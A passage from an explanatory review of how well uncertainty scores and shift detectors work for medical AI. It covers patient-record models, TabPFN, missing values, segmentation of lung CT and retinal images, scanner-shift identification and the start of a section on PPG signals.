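No method reliably found the unseen patient groups, with the clear exception of newborns, whose values differed most from the training data. The autoencoder and the density model also performed close to chance for many groups, though they avoided the networks' worst failures. They did best at recognising patients from the other database.

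Two of these results show that detecting a shift is not a reliable way to find poor predictions. Records from the two databases hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one predicted deaths in the other well. When the researchers left emergency admissions out of training, the scores barely distinguished these patients from others, so an alarm based on the scores would have missed them, even though the AUROC for predicting death in this group was only 0.71 to 0.74.

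### Why do impossible values look safe?

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) gives a proof that explains why the corrupted values had this effect. The cause is the same straight-line extrapolation that gave patient C a predicted risk of 98%. The proof applies to classifiers built from ReLU units, a common type of unit that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible records into a finite number of regions, and within each region the log-odds change linearly with the inputs.

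If one value in a record is multiplied by larger and larger factors, the record eventually enters a region it never leaves, where the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. For example, if the log-odds of death are −2 + 0.2z, where z is a laboratory value measured in standard deviations above average, the predicted probability of death approaches 1 as z increases.

| Value multiplied by | z | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Entropy |
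|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.6 | 17% | 0.65 bits |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits |
| 100 | 200 | 38 | almost 100% | almost 0 bits |

The prediction for an ordinary patient has some entropy because nobody can predict death perfectly. The prediction for a corrupted record loses this entropy, so ranking by entropy puts the corrupted record below the ordinary one, and the AUROC for detecting corrupted records falls below 0.5.

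Using several networks helps only if they extrapolate in different directions, which they did not for patient C. If four of five networks approach a risk of 100% and one approaches 0%, the average approaches 80% and mutual information levels off at 0.72 bits. That is high enough to raise an alarm, but it is the same whether the value is 100 or 10,000 times too large. Ulmer and Cinà proved that the highest class probability, the variance between networks, total entropy and mutual information all level off in this way. Diverse networks are more likely to split between risks near 0% and near 100%, which may explain why the anchored ensemble did better.

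The proof assumes that the growing value still affects every output in the outermost region. In an artificial example, this assumption failed for about 6% of the plotted points. The proof also doesn't cover categories, such as sex or diagnosis codes, because they can't be scaled up like numbers.

It also doesn't explain the failure on emergency admissions, whose values are not extreme. Ulmer and colleagues suggest a simpler reason, that the records of groups like this are scattered among those of other patients. Many variables differ on average between the group and other patients, but the ranges overlap so much that a single record is weak evidence of which group a patient belongs to.

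### Do newer detectors do better?

The benchmark *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023; published in a medical informatics journal in 2025) repeated these tests with newer methods. It used 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database, and again predicted death in hospital. It compared seven density-based models with 17 detectors that work on top of a trained network. None of the 17 uses disagreement between networks, so the benchmark updates the evidence on unfamiliarity scores but not on epistemic scores.

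The table gives the AUROC of four detectors when the familiar patients came from MIMIC-IV. The detectors in the first two columns use the network's highest class probability. The Mahalanobis distance uses the internal features of a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers.

| Unfamiliar cases | Probability, simple network | Probability, transformer | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder |
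|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from eICU | 0.13 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patients first admitted to other care units | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Patients aged 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A distance measure or an autoencoder identified records from the other database almost perfectly. A simple network's confidence did much worse than guessing, as in the earlier result. Switching to a transformer, a network that weighs the relationships between inputs, removed most of this overconfidence. In a small artificial example, though, the transformer still became more confident as inputs moved away from the data in some directions.

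Patients from a different age group were nearly undetectable. In eICU, the best AUROC for any method on this test was 0.52. Patients from different care units were easier to detect, but even with an AUROC of 0.79, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients would catch only about 31% of unfamiliar ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.57, it would catch about 8%.

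A detector may not need to flag the younger patients, since the model may predict just as well for a 60-year-old whose record looks like a typical 75-year-old's. The corrupted values are a fairer test because they are certainly wrong. Even the best method in the table often missed a tenfold error in a single value. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detection is almost solved for shifts as large as a change of database, but not for smaller ones. They also warn that their results may not apply to records less detailed than those from intensive care.

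### What do tabular foundation models change?

TabPFN is the best-known tabular foundation model, a type of network that can make predictions on a new table without further training. Its developers trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives it the records and outcomes of past patients along with a new patient's record, and it returns a prediction in a single pass. The prediction approximates the Bayesian average over possible explanations of the data, so it reflects both data noise and model ignorance.

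TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, does not separate data noise from model ignorance. In *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared it with Gaussian processes, which estimate the noise and the uncertainty about the underlying curve separately. They tested mostly on engineering formulas and never on clinical data. Training an ensemble of foundation models to separate the two costs far too much for a hospital.

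Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, found a way to recover the split from outside the model. They add the past records one at a time and watch how the prediction for the new patient changes. If Δₖ is the change caused by record k, the epistemic variance after n records is approximately

(1/n²) × Σ k²Δₖ²

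In an ordinary average, record k moves the result by roughly 1/k of the difference between its value and the average so far, and the factor k² cancels that shrinkage. Suppose all patients have identical records and a 20% risk. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points after 100 patients and 2 points after 400, the same as the usual standard error of a proportion. The rest of the total variance is aleatoric (data noise).

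The method mostly behaved as expected on artificial data, with the epistemic part shrinking as records were added. But on two of these tasks, it failed for points far from the data. TabPFN gave every class about the same probability there, which is sensible with so little data nearby and clearly better than what the ReLU networks did. However, its prediction also hardly changed as records were added, so the formula found almost no epistemic uncertainty and attributed nearly all the uncertainty to noise. A clinician who trusted that label would order another test for the patient, when the model actually needs data from similar patients. Fortini and colleagues also had to assume how quickly TabPFN's predictions converge, because they could not measure it reliably.

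TabPFN doesn't always become less confident far from the data, either. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 14 tables, a few of them biomedical. The detectors were meant to accept new people from classes the model had learned and flag classes it had never seen. In medicine, this means telling a new patient with a familiar disease from a patient with an unknown one. On a dementia table and two non-medical ones, TabPFN was more confident about records far from its data. Its confidence separated the unknown class with an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.23, while distance to the nearest known records reached at least 0.83 on the dementia table.

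Distances had the opposite weakness, because they were also large for new people. With the model's data held fixed, 13 of 14 detectors scored records from new people or groups as more unusual than records from known ones. Random test splits hide this when the same person appears in both the training and test data. Wu and colleagues corrected for it by leaving out one group at a time and recording how its members scored. Their combined score had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for a tuned distance to the nearest records. Any clinical alarm needs the same precaution, because a hospital that sets its threshold on patients already in the training data should expect too many false alarms on new ones.

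### Can an alarm respond only to harmful shifts?

Foundation models lose accuracy under distribution shift, as older models do. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine foundation models on three tables, covering home loans, voting and raised lead levels in children's blood, and reported drops in AUROC of 0.003 to 0.060. The largest drop was on the blood lead table, the only one about health. There, the models received data on 11,807 children from one side of a poverty threshold and made predictions for children on the other side. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, but none avoided a drop. These drops may understate the damage, because a shift can ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

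Since some shifts do harm and others do not, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed an alarm called CALD to respond only to the harmful ones. It tests a batch of 128 new cases as follows:

1. Take a small set of familiar cases with known outcomes.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the foundation model to stay correct on those cases while contradicting its own predictions for the new batch.
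3. Measure the remaining error on the familiar cases.
4. Compare that error with the errors from repeating the exercise on familiar batches, and raise an alarm if it is unusually low.

The model can change its predictions for the new cases without losing what it has learned about the familiar ones when the two groups differ. If they are similar, these two goals conflict and the error stays high.

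Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. CALD had the best overall balance between catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones, but its results on the three medical datasets were less encouraging. The table shows how often each method responded correctly, as a share of batches. A correct response was an alarm for the harmful shifts and no alarm for the harmless one.

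| Medical dataset | Change in accuracy | Correct response | Model's confidence | Mahalanobis distance | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | −15.6 points | Alarm | 74% | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 points | Silence | 64% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Cancer in tissue slides (image features) | −8.9 points | Alarm | 97% | 43% | 19% | 100% |

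On the diabetes data, where the model became slightly more accurate, CALD raised a false alarm for at least 92% of the batches. The model's ordinary confidence gave a better balance on the two tables of patient records. Two tables are too few to show that CALD works in medicine or to recommend confidence instead, especially since confidence failed so badly on intensive care records. The published results also used known shifted cases to help choose a learning rate for each dataset. A hospital would not have those cases in advance, although a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

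No method, however well designed, can tell from the inputs alone whether a shift will make a model less accurate. Suppose the share of older patients at a hospital rises from 20% to 40%. If a model is right for 90% of patients at every age, its accuracy stays at 90%. If it is right for 95% of younger patients but only 75% of older ones, its accuracy falls from 91% to 87%. The inputs change in the same way in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that the harm depends on whether the shift brings in more of the cases the model gets wrong. Finding that out requires outcomes for at least a sample of the new patients.

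### What does a missing value mean?

Most patient records have gaps, and a gap can cause any of the three kinds of uncertainty. In the ovarian cancer data, CA125 was missing for 31% of the women. Barreñada and colleagues estimated the missing values from the other five predictors, assuming that the recorded information explained which women had no result.

For a single patient, a missing test result acts as data noise. Suppose a woman's CA125 has not been measured. Her risk of cancer would be 5% if it were low and 35% if it were high, and both are equally likely, so her risk is 20%. If the log-odds of cancer rise linearly with CA125, filling in the middle value gives 14% instead. Five networks given this value may all return 14%, with an epistemic score of zero. Yet the blood test could change the decision, because a low result would put her below the 10% referral threshold. The test would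 also reduce the entropy of the prediction from 0.72 to 0.61 bits on average. A developer can show this uncertainty by running the model on several plausible CA125 values and reporting the spread of the predictions.

Choosing how to fill in missing values adds model ignorance. Two careful teams can use different methods and get different risks for the same woman, which is why Barreñada and colleagues included missing data among their six measurement variations. An ensemble whose members all use the same method does not capture this uncertainty. Removing incomplete records does not solve the problem, and Barreñada and colleagues list doing so without good reason among the practices experts discourage. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values from their benchmark, so its results may not hold for the incomplete records hospitals have.

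Missing values can also suggest that a record came from a different hospital, because hospitals order different tests. Whether a detector picks this up depends on how developers prepare the data. Filling gaps with the average makes a record look more typical than it is. For example, if a complete record has 20 independent measurements, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its expected squared distance from the average is 20. If 15 values are missing and developers replace them with zeros, the expected squared distance is only 5, so a detector based on this distance would usually rate the mostly empty record as more typical than a complete one.

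Ulmer and colleagues filled in missing values with averages, but they also gave the models the number of times staff had taken each measurement. Azizmalayeri and colleagues included such counts too. A detector can use them to recognise an unusual pattern of testing, which may partly explain why the two intensive care databases were so easy to tell apart. If so, some of that success came from differences in how hospitals monitor patients, and those differences don't necessarily make the predictions worse.

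According to Johnson and colleagues, the artificial tables used to train recent versions of TabPFN include missing values, so the model can accept incomplete records. But these missing values may not follow the same pattern as those in patient records, because doctors tend to order a test when they suspect something.

A hospital can check for a change in testing habits without a model. If 31% of patients in the training data lacked a CA125 result, about 62 in a batch of 200 should lack one. A count of 30 would be almost five standard deviations too low. That would be a good reason to check the method for filling in missing values against local patients before relying on it, though it would not show that the predictions had become worse.

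## Does the separation work on medical images?

Medical images allow a partial check on an aleatoric (data noise) score, because several experts can label the same image and the score should be high where they disagree. A patient record contains only one outcome, which doesn't show how uncertain that outcome was beforehand. The image check is only partial because experts also disagree for reasons other than data noise, and sometimes they all make the same mistake.

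### What does disagreement between experts measure?

Many studies use LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans in which four radiologists outlined lung nodules. Each outline labels every pixel as nodule or background, a task called segmentation. The variance of the four labels for a pixel is 0 if all four radiologists include it and 0.25 if only two do. Calculating this variance for every pixel gives a map of the radiologists' disagreement. Researchers compare this map with the model's uncertainty map using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated.

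Models can learn to reproduce radiologists' disagreement. Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a network that draws a different plausible outline each time it runs (*Aleatoric Uncertainty Medical Image Segmentation Estimation via Flow Matching*). At each training step, they gave it one randomly chosen radiologist's outline. The cross-correlation between the spread of 15 generated outlines and the radiologists' outlines was 0.835 on lung CT and 0.789 on MRI scans of nasopharyngeal cancer, which grows behind the nose. The method measures only aleatoric uncertainty, and they warn that it may be unreliable on out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

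Expert votes can also help identify which of a model's predictions are wrong. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, trained one ensemble on the correct labels and used the variance of its predictions as the epistemic (model ignorance) score. They then trained a copy of the ensemble to predict the experts' average vote, and took the aleatoric (data noise) score from the copy. To test the sum of the two scores, they withheld the most uncertain predictions and measured how far performance on the rest fell short of what a perfect ranking would achieve. Compared with taking both scores from the first ensemble, using the copy reduced this shortfall by 49% on blood-typing images and on retinal photographs, but by only 7% on lung CT.

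The accuracy of the experts mattered more than their number. On the blood-typing images, where experts could mark an answer as unsure, votes from all six gave a shortfall of 2.4 thousandths. Votes from the most accurate expert alone gave 2.5 thousandths, and those from the least accurate gave 6.6. An unskilled annotator's votes therefore reflect the annotator's own limits as well as the noise in the image.

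Some disagreement between annotators comes from habit. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) compared two people who marked organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from patients' tumours. One marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. Their F1-score, a measure of agreement, was 0.63 out of 1. The difference in counts meant that it could not have been much above 0.8, even if the first person had marked everything the second did. The paper describes the difference as aleatoric uncertainty, although a shared definition of what to mark might remove much of it.

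*Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) estimates each annotator's systematic bias and random variability separately. A team can use these estimates to decide whether to spend its labelling budget on common definitions or on making each annotator more consistent. In the model, each annotator's bias is the same for every image, so it can't yet represent people who disagree only about certain structures.

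Majority labels hide disagreement in tests as well as in training, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that this biases the tests against models that express uncertainty. Suppose three of five radiologists see a nodule, and one model gives it a probability of 0.6 while another gives 0.99. The overconfident model has a lower logarithmic loss against the majority label (0.01 bits compared with 0.74) but a higher average loss against the five separate votes (2.67 bits compared with 0.97).

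### When experts make the same mistake

Expert disagreement can't reveal an error that all the experts share. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network to recognise eight skin conditions in magnified photographs. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been unrelated to the image, they would have shared between about 0 and 3. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly.

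When most of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis, they were right for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. Among the difficult images, the majority recognised none of 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, and mistook 18 of 58 melanomas for ordinary moles. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain these results, because biopsies had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 difficult images whose label source the researchers could trace.

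The dermatologists also disagreed more about the difficult images. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.275 for these and 0.456 for the others. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning on average, but it can fail for an individual patient. If all six dermatologists mistake a melanoma for a mole, their labels show no uncertainty, and only the biopsy reveals the error.

Cino and colleagues conclude that the difficult images are intrinsically ambiguous, which would make the uncertainty aleatoric. Image quality explains part of the difficulty. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other defects, and such images were more common in the difficult group. But the networks had overlapping training data, and both they and the dermatologists may have missed a sign that is visible in the image, so their shared errors don't prove that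 a better model would also fail.

### What did the chest X-ray benchmark find?

Baur and colleagues tested whether uncertainty scores from 13 methods work on chest X-rays, using the large public dataset MIMIC-CXR-JPG. For each image, the dataset labels 14 findings, such as pneumonia, as present, absent or uncertain. They applied the methods to two small networks: ResNet-18, a convolutional network that combines local patterns in an image, and ViT-Tiny, a transformer. They trained five models per method.

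| Task | Measure | Result for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Detect artificially degraded images | AUROC | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Identify findings labelled uncertain | AUROC | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Identify wrong predictions | AUROC | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Withhold the most uncertain predictions | Average accuracy as more are withheld | 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Give calibrated probabilities | Average gap between probability and frequency | Below 0.04 |

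The choice of method mattered most for detecting degraded images. On the transformer, only the deep ensemble and the shallow ensemble, in which several output layers share one network, had an AUROC above 0.9. On ResNet-18, evidential deep learning and SWAG also passed 0.9, but evidential deep learning was badly calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.4 on both networks.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. For the first four tasks, Baur and colleagues calculated a total, an aleatoric and an epistemic score for each method, and reported whichever did best. A hospital would have to choose its score in advance.

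An AUROC of 0.60 for identifying uncertain labels is only slightly better than guessing, but this may be partly because of how the labels were made. Software assigned them from the wording of radiologists' reports, marking a finding as uncertain when the radiologist hedged, for example by writing "possible pneumonia". The label therefore reflects how one radiologist phrased a report, which can depend on the patient's history as well as the image. It is weaker evidence of data noise than several independent readings would be.

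Baur and colleagues compared how well aleatoric and epistemic scores detected the degraded images. They treated these images as out-of-distribution, so they expected the epistemic score to do better. On the transformer, it did so for only three of the nine methods that allow a split: the deep ensemble, the shallow ensemble and a method that masks parts of the network's attention. On ResNet-18, it did so for four of seven, again including both ensembles. With the other methods, the aleatoric score detected the degraded images about as well or better.

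The two scores were also correlated for almost all methods, though the strength varied. The correlations were negative for the deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout with ResNet-18 on the degraded images. Overall, ensembles had the best performance and the clearest separation, despite sharing pretrained weights.

### Is a blurred X-ray noisy or unfamiliar?

The alterations included random noise, motion blur, darkened corners and masked areas. Together they lowered the models' diagnostic AUROC by about 20%. A blurred X-ray can be both noisy and unfamiliar, so a high aleatoric score on one is correct and doesn't show that the score fails to separate data noise from unfamiliarity.

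Two other experiments would be more informative. Developers could include many blurred X-rays in the training data, so that blur is noisy but familiar. Blurred test images should then raise only the aleatoric score. Developers could also test on sharp images from a new scanner, which should raise the epistemic or unfamiliarity score and leave the aleatoric score about the same.

The correlations on unaltered images avoid this problem. Among images with at least one uncertain label, the two scores correlated above 0.4 on the transformer and above 0.3 on ResNet-18, except with SWAG, where they were uncorrelated. But correlations of that size could arise if difficult findings are also rare. The benchmark did not report whether aleatoric scores identified uncertain labels better than epistemic scores did. The benchmark gives good reason to distrust the split from most single-network methods,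 but it can't show how much of the overlap is a mistake.

Finding a model's errors is not a clean test of separation either, because a score can find errors without measuring the source of uncertainty it is named after. *CUPID* (2026), a method that adds aleatoric and epistemic scores to an existing network, found errors best with the aleatoric score on glaucoma images (AUROC 0.870) and with the epistemic score on skin lesions (0.855). The paper's interpretation, that data noise dominates in the glaucoma model and model uncertainty matters more for the skin lesions, may be right, but these results alone don't establish it.

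### What ValUES found in segmentation

Segmentation allows a more detailed test because the model gives an uncertainty score for every pixel. In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores for data noise and model ignorance each respond only to the source they are meant to measure. They used artificial shapes, lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI and street scenes. For the lung nodules, the distribution shift was a change in nodule type, such as training on benign nodules and testing on malignant ones.

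| Question | If separation were perfect | Artificial shapes | Lung CT | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aleatoric score match disagreement? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Does the epistemic score match disagreement? | No | No | Often | No |
| Does the epistemic score detect the shift? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the aleatoric score detect the shift? | No | Depends on the noise in the data | Partly | Mostly not |

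The separation worked on artificial shapes but was unreliable on lung CT. Radiologists disagreed mostly about the borders of nodules, and the epistemic scores were often high there too. Epistemic scores had a larger advantage over total and aleatoric scores in detecting shifts when the familiar images contained more noise. Noise raises the total and aleatoric scores of many familiar images, which makes them harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones.

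Kahl and colleagues also found that test-time augmentation, which many researchers use to estimate data noise, behaved more like a measure of model ignorance. Its disagreement score behaved much like an ensemble's and often did better than Monte Carlo dropout. A developer who uses it to decide which scans to repeat may therefore be measuring the model's weaknesses instead of the scan's quality.

Researchers still differ over what counts as success. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty maps with expert disagreement on retinal and prostate images. It reports that its method matched the disagreement best on all three maps, and presents this as an advantage. Under the *ValUES* standard, however, an epistemic map that closely follows expert disagreement indicates poor separation.

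### Nineteen combinations of methods

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) built on *ValUES* but criticised it on three points. *ValUES* tested aleatoric and epistemic methods one at a time, so it couldn't show how they interact. It created noise in the street scenes by randomly swapping labels such as "car" for a second version of the same label, a pattern that a simple hand-written rule could reproduce. It also applied the entropy split to networks with no epistemic method, which Christensen and colleagues consider unjustified.

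They combined four ways of modelling data noise with five options for model ignorance. The simplest noise model was a softmax network, which outputs one set of probabilities per pixel. The other three generate several plausible outlines: stochastic segmentation networks, the Probabilistic U-Net and diffusion models. The options for model ignorance were a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, two versions of SWAG and no method at all. A softmax network with no method for model ignorance gives only one answer, so 19 of the 20 combinations were usable.

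The researchers trained every combination on three datasets:

- **Lung CT:** 15,096 slices from LIDC-IDRI, each with outlines from four radiologists.
- **Nasopharyngeal MRI:** 2,260 slices from 120 scans, each with tumour outlines from four radiologists.
- **Retinal photographs:** 1,345 images from the Chákṣu collection, in which five eye specialists outlined the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the cup at its centre.

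Each combination had three tasks. The epistemic score should be best at detecting OOD images, the aleatoric score should best match expert disagreement, and total uncertainty should give the best calibration. To summarise whether the expected score won, the study uses an entanglement proxy:

Δ = s × (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

Here U_c is the performance of the score that should do best, and U_i is the performance of the alternative. The sign s is +1 when higher values are better and −1 when lower values are better. If an epistemic score detects OOD images with an AUROC of 0.8 and the aleatoric score reaches 0.6, Δ is 0.18. If they do equally well, Δ is 0, and if the two AUROCs are swapped, Δ is −0.18.

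The proxy depends only on the ratio of the two AUROCs, which can hide differences between methods. Epistemic and aleatoric AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.50 give a Δ of 0.12, and so do 0.96 and 0.80. In the first case, the aleatoric score doesn't detect the shift, but the epistemic score barely does either. In the second, the epistemic score detects the shift very well, but the aleatoric score also responds strongly to it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that Δ doesn't measure statistical dependence between the scores, and recommend using it to compare methods on the same task.

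The expected score performed best for most combinations and tasks, and ensembles usually had the best proxy values. However, how well the combinations detected OOD images also depended on the noise model, especially on lung CT, which should not happen if the scores are separate. The table shows the average performance rank of five combinations across the three tasks, where 1 is best and 19 is worst.

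| Noise model and epistemic method | Lung CT | Nasopharyngeal MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, deep ensemble | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Softmax, Monte Carlo dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Stochastic segmentation network, deep ensemble | 7.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Diffusion, deep ensemble | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Diffusion, no epistemic method | 12.3 | 15.3 | 17.7 |

The plain softmax ensemble was the best overall, and only the diffusion ensemble beat it on lung CT. The softmax ensemble also had the best average proxy rank on all three datasets, so a developer who doesn't need to generate several possible outlines has little reason to use a more complicated noise model. Monte Carlo dropout was the best alternative that needs less compute, by a small margin.

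The epistemic scores were small despite the good ranks. For every combination with an epistemic method, the average epistemic score on OOD images was less than 0.2 times the aleatoric score, or less than 17% of the total, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic scores by a constant to make them comparable did not help.

Christensen and colleagues attribute the low ratio to epistemic collapse, the loss of disagreement in large networks, but they did not vary network size and so could not test this directly. The entropy formula may also contribute, because it gives a small epistemic score even when models differ moderately. Whatever the cause, a clinician can't read an epistemic share of 10% as a 10% chance that the model lacks knowledge.

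### Why large lesions can look unfamiliar

To flag whole scans, a hospital has to combine thousands of pixel scores into one number, and lesion size can distort the result. Suppose a model's uncertainty is 0.5 bits per pixel along a nodule's border and zero elsewhere. A round nodule with a radius of 5 pixels has about 31 border pixels, and one with a radius of 20 pixels has about 126.

| Image-level score | Small nodule | Large nodule |
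|---|---|---|
| Sum over all pixels | 16 bits | 63 bits |
| Sum divided by the nodule's area | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sum divided by the border's length | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The large nodule seems four times as uncertain as the small one under the plain sum, or under an average over images of equal size. Dividing the sum by area makes the small nodule seem more uncertain. Only dividing by the length of the border gives both the same score.

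Christensen and colleagues compared five ways of combining pixel scores. Dividing by border length worked best on lung CT, and averaging only the pixels above a threshold worked worst. The choice mattered less on the other two datasets. Kahl and colleagues had also found that summed scores increase with object size, and that the best way of combining pixels varied between datasets. They recommend testing several, which requires no retraining. Without such a test, an alarm for unfamiliar scans could mostly flag patients with large lesions.

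The choice of images can also change what the aleatoric score means. *ValUES* used only nodules that all four radiologists had outlined, so they disagreed mainly about borders. The later study included slices in which up to three radiologists had marked nothing, and on those slices they disagreed mainly about whether a nodule was present. Results from the same scans can therefore concern different clinical questions.

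### Does a new camera have the same effect as added blur?

Christensen and colleagues created OOD lung CT images by adding blur or noise or changing the contrast. For MRI, they imitated common scanner artifacts and differences in brightness. These alterations are easy to control, but some add data noise, as in the chest X-ray benchmark.

The retinal photographs included a real change of camera. The researchers trained on images from a Remidio camera and tested on 264 more from the same camera and 271 from Bosch and Forus cameras. They cropped the images separately for each device so that the optic disc took up a similar share of the picture, which stopped the models from recognising a camera by the size of the disc. The Bosch and Forus images may still show different patients, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the camera.

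Ensembles kept their advantage on the retinal dataset. For each of the four noise models, the ensemble had a better average proxy rank than dropout, SWAG or no epistemic method. On lung CT, where the shifts were artificial, this was true for only three of the four. These ranks also include calibration and agreement with experts, so they can't show how well the models recognised the new cameras, but they suggest that the ensembles' advantage is not limited to artificial shifts.

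Real device changes can also leave a model's predictions almost unchanged. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in batches of 250 mammography exams. A test on the model's output probabilities detected only 25% of these shifts, while most tests on image features detected at least 80%. A high AUROC on blurred X-rays is therefore weak evidence that a hospital would notice a new scanner from the model's probabilities.

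### Which kind of shift has occurred?

An imaging service needs to know what has changed because the remedies differ. If a disease has become more or less common, adjusting the model's probabilities may be enough. If a scanner has changed the images, that adjustment can make calibration worse, and the service may have to correct the images or retrain the model. Roschewitz and colleagues designed a method to distinguish these situations without any new diagnoses. It compares a batch of new images with a reference set of 1,000 to 4,000 images:

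1. Compare the model's output probabilities in the two sets. Separately, compare image features from a self-supervised network, which has learned to describe images without using labels. Continue if either comparison finds a shift.
2. Estimate from the output probabilities how common the disease is in the new batch.
3. Resample the reference set so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, report a label shift.
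5. If the features still differ, report a covariate shift. If the output probabilities differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds.

Suppose 20% of the reference patients have pneumonia and the method estimates that 10% of the new batch do. It resamples the reference set so that 10% have pneumonia. If the two sets of images now look alike, the fall in pneumonia explains the change. If they still look different, something else has changed too, such as the scanner.

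The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by varying how common the disease was, the share of women, or the mix of scanners or source datasets, and repeated each test 200 times. The table shows how often the method identified the correct kind of shift, averaged over datasets and sizes of shift.

| What changed | Size of the batch | Correctly identified |
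|---|---|---|
| How common the disease was | 500 images | 85% |
| How common the disease was | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or source of the images | 500 images (250 exams for mammography) | 89% |
| Disease frequency and image characteristics together | 1,000 images | 85% |

Both kinds of comparison were necessary. On chest X-rays, comparing output probabilities detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, no better than the expected false-alarm rate. Comparing image features missed more than half of the changes in disease frequency, even with 1,000 images. Self-supervised features detected subtle changes better than features from the diagnostic model, whose training does less to preserve details unrelated to the disease. With no shift, the combined detector raised false alarms about 5% of the time, and slightly more often on mammograms.

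The method cannot tell a new scanner from a new mix of patients, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information such as age and sex, and a hospital can usually look up which scanner produced an image. Step 2 also depends on the model's predictions, so if a new scanner made the model predict disease more often, the method could report a change in disease frequency that had not happened.

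As with patient records, a correctly identified shift may still be harmless, and the service would need some confirmed diagnoses to find out. At 50 X-rays a day, collecting a batch of 500 also takes ten working days.

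## Does the separation work on physiological time series?

In a physiological time series, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), data quality can change from one second to the next. Many recent tests of uncertainty scores on such signals use photoplethysmography (PPG). A PPG sensor shines light on the skin and measures how much of it the tissue reflects or lets through. Each heartbeat briefly changes the volume of blood under the sensor, so the recording has one wave per beat. The spacing of the waves shows the heart's rhythm, and their shape carries information about blood flow and the blood vessels. Hospitals have used PPG since the 1980s to monitor pulse and blood oxygen, and smartwatches now use it too.

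Developers hope to use PPG for two harder tasks, which are estimating blood pressure without a cuff and detecting atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

### What is different about a signal?

Noise in a signal comes in bursts. A watch may record cleanly for an hour, slip on the wrist for ten seconds and then record cleanly again. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, cite a finding that even in people at rest, nearly a third of night-time recordings were too poor to interpret. A noisy segment is often easy to replace, because the device can record another one.

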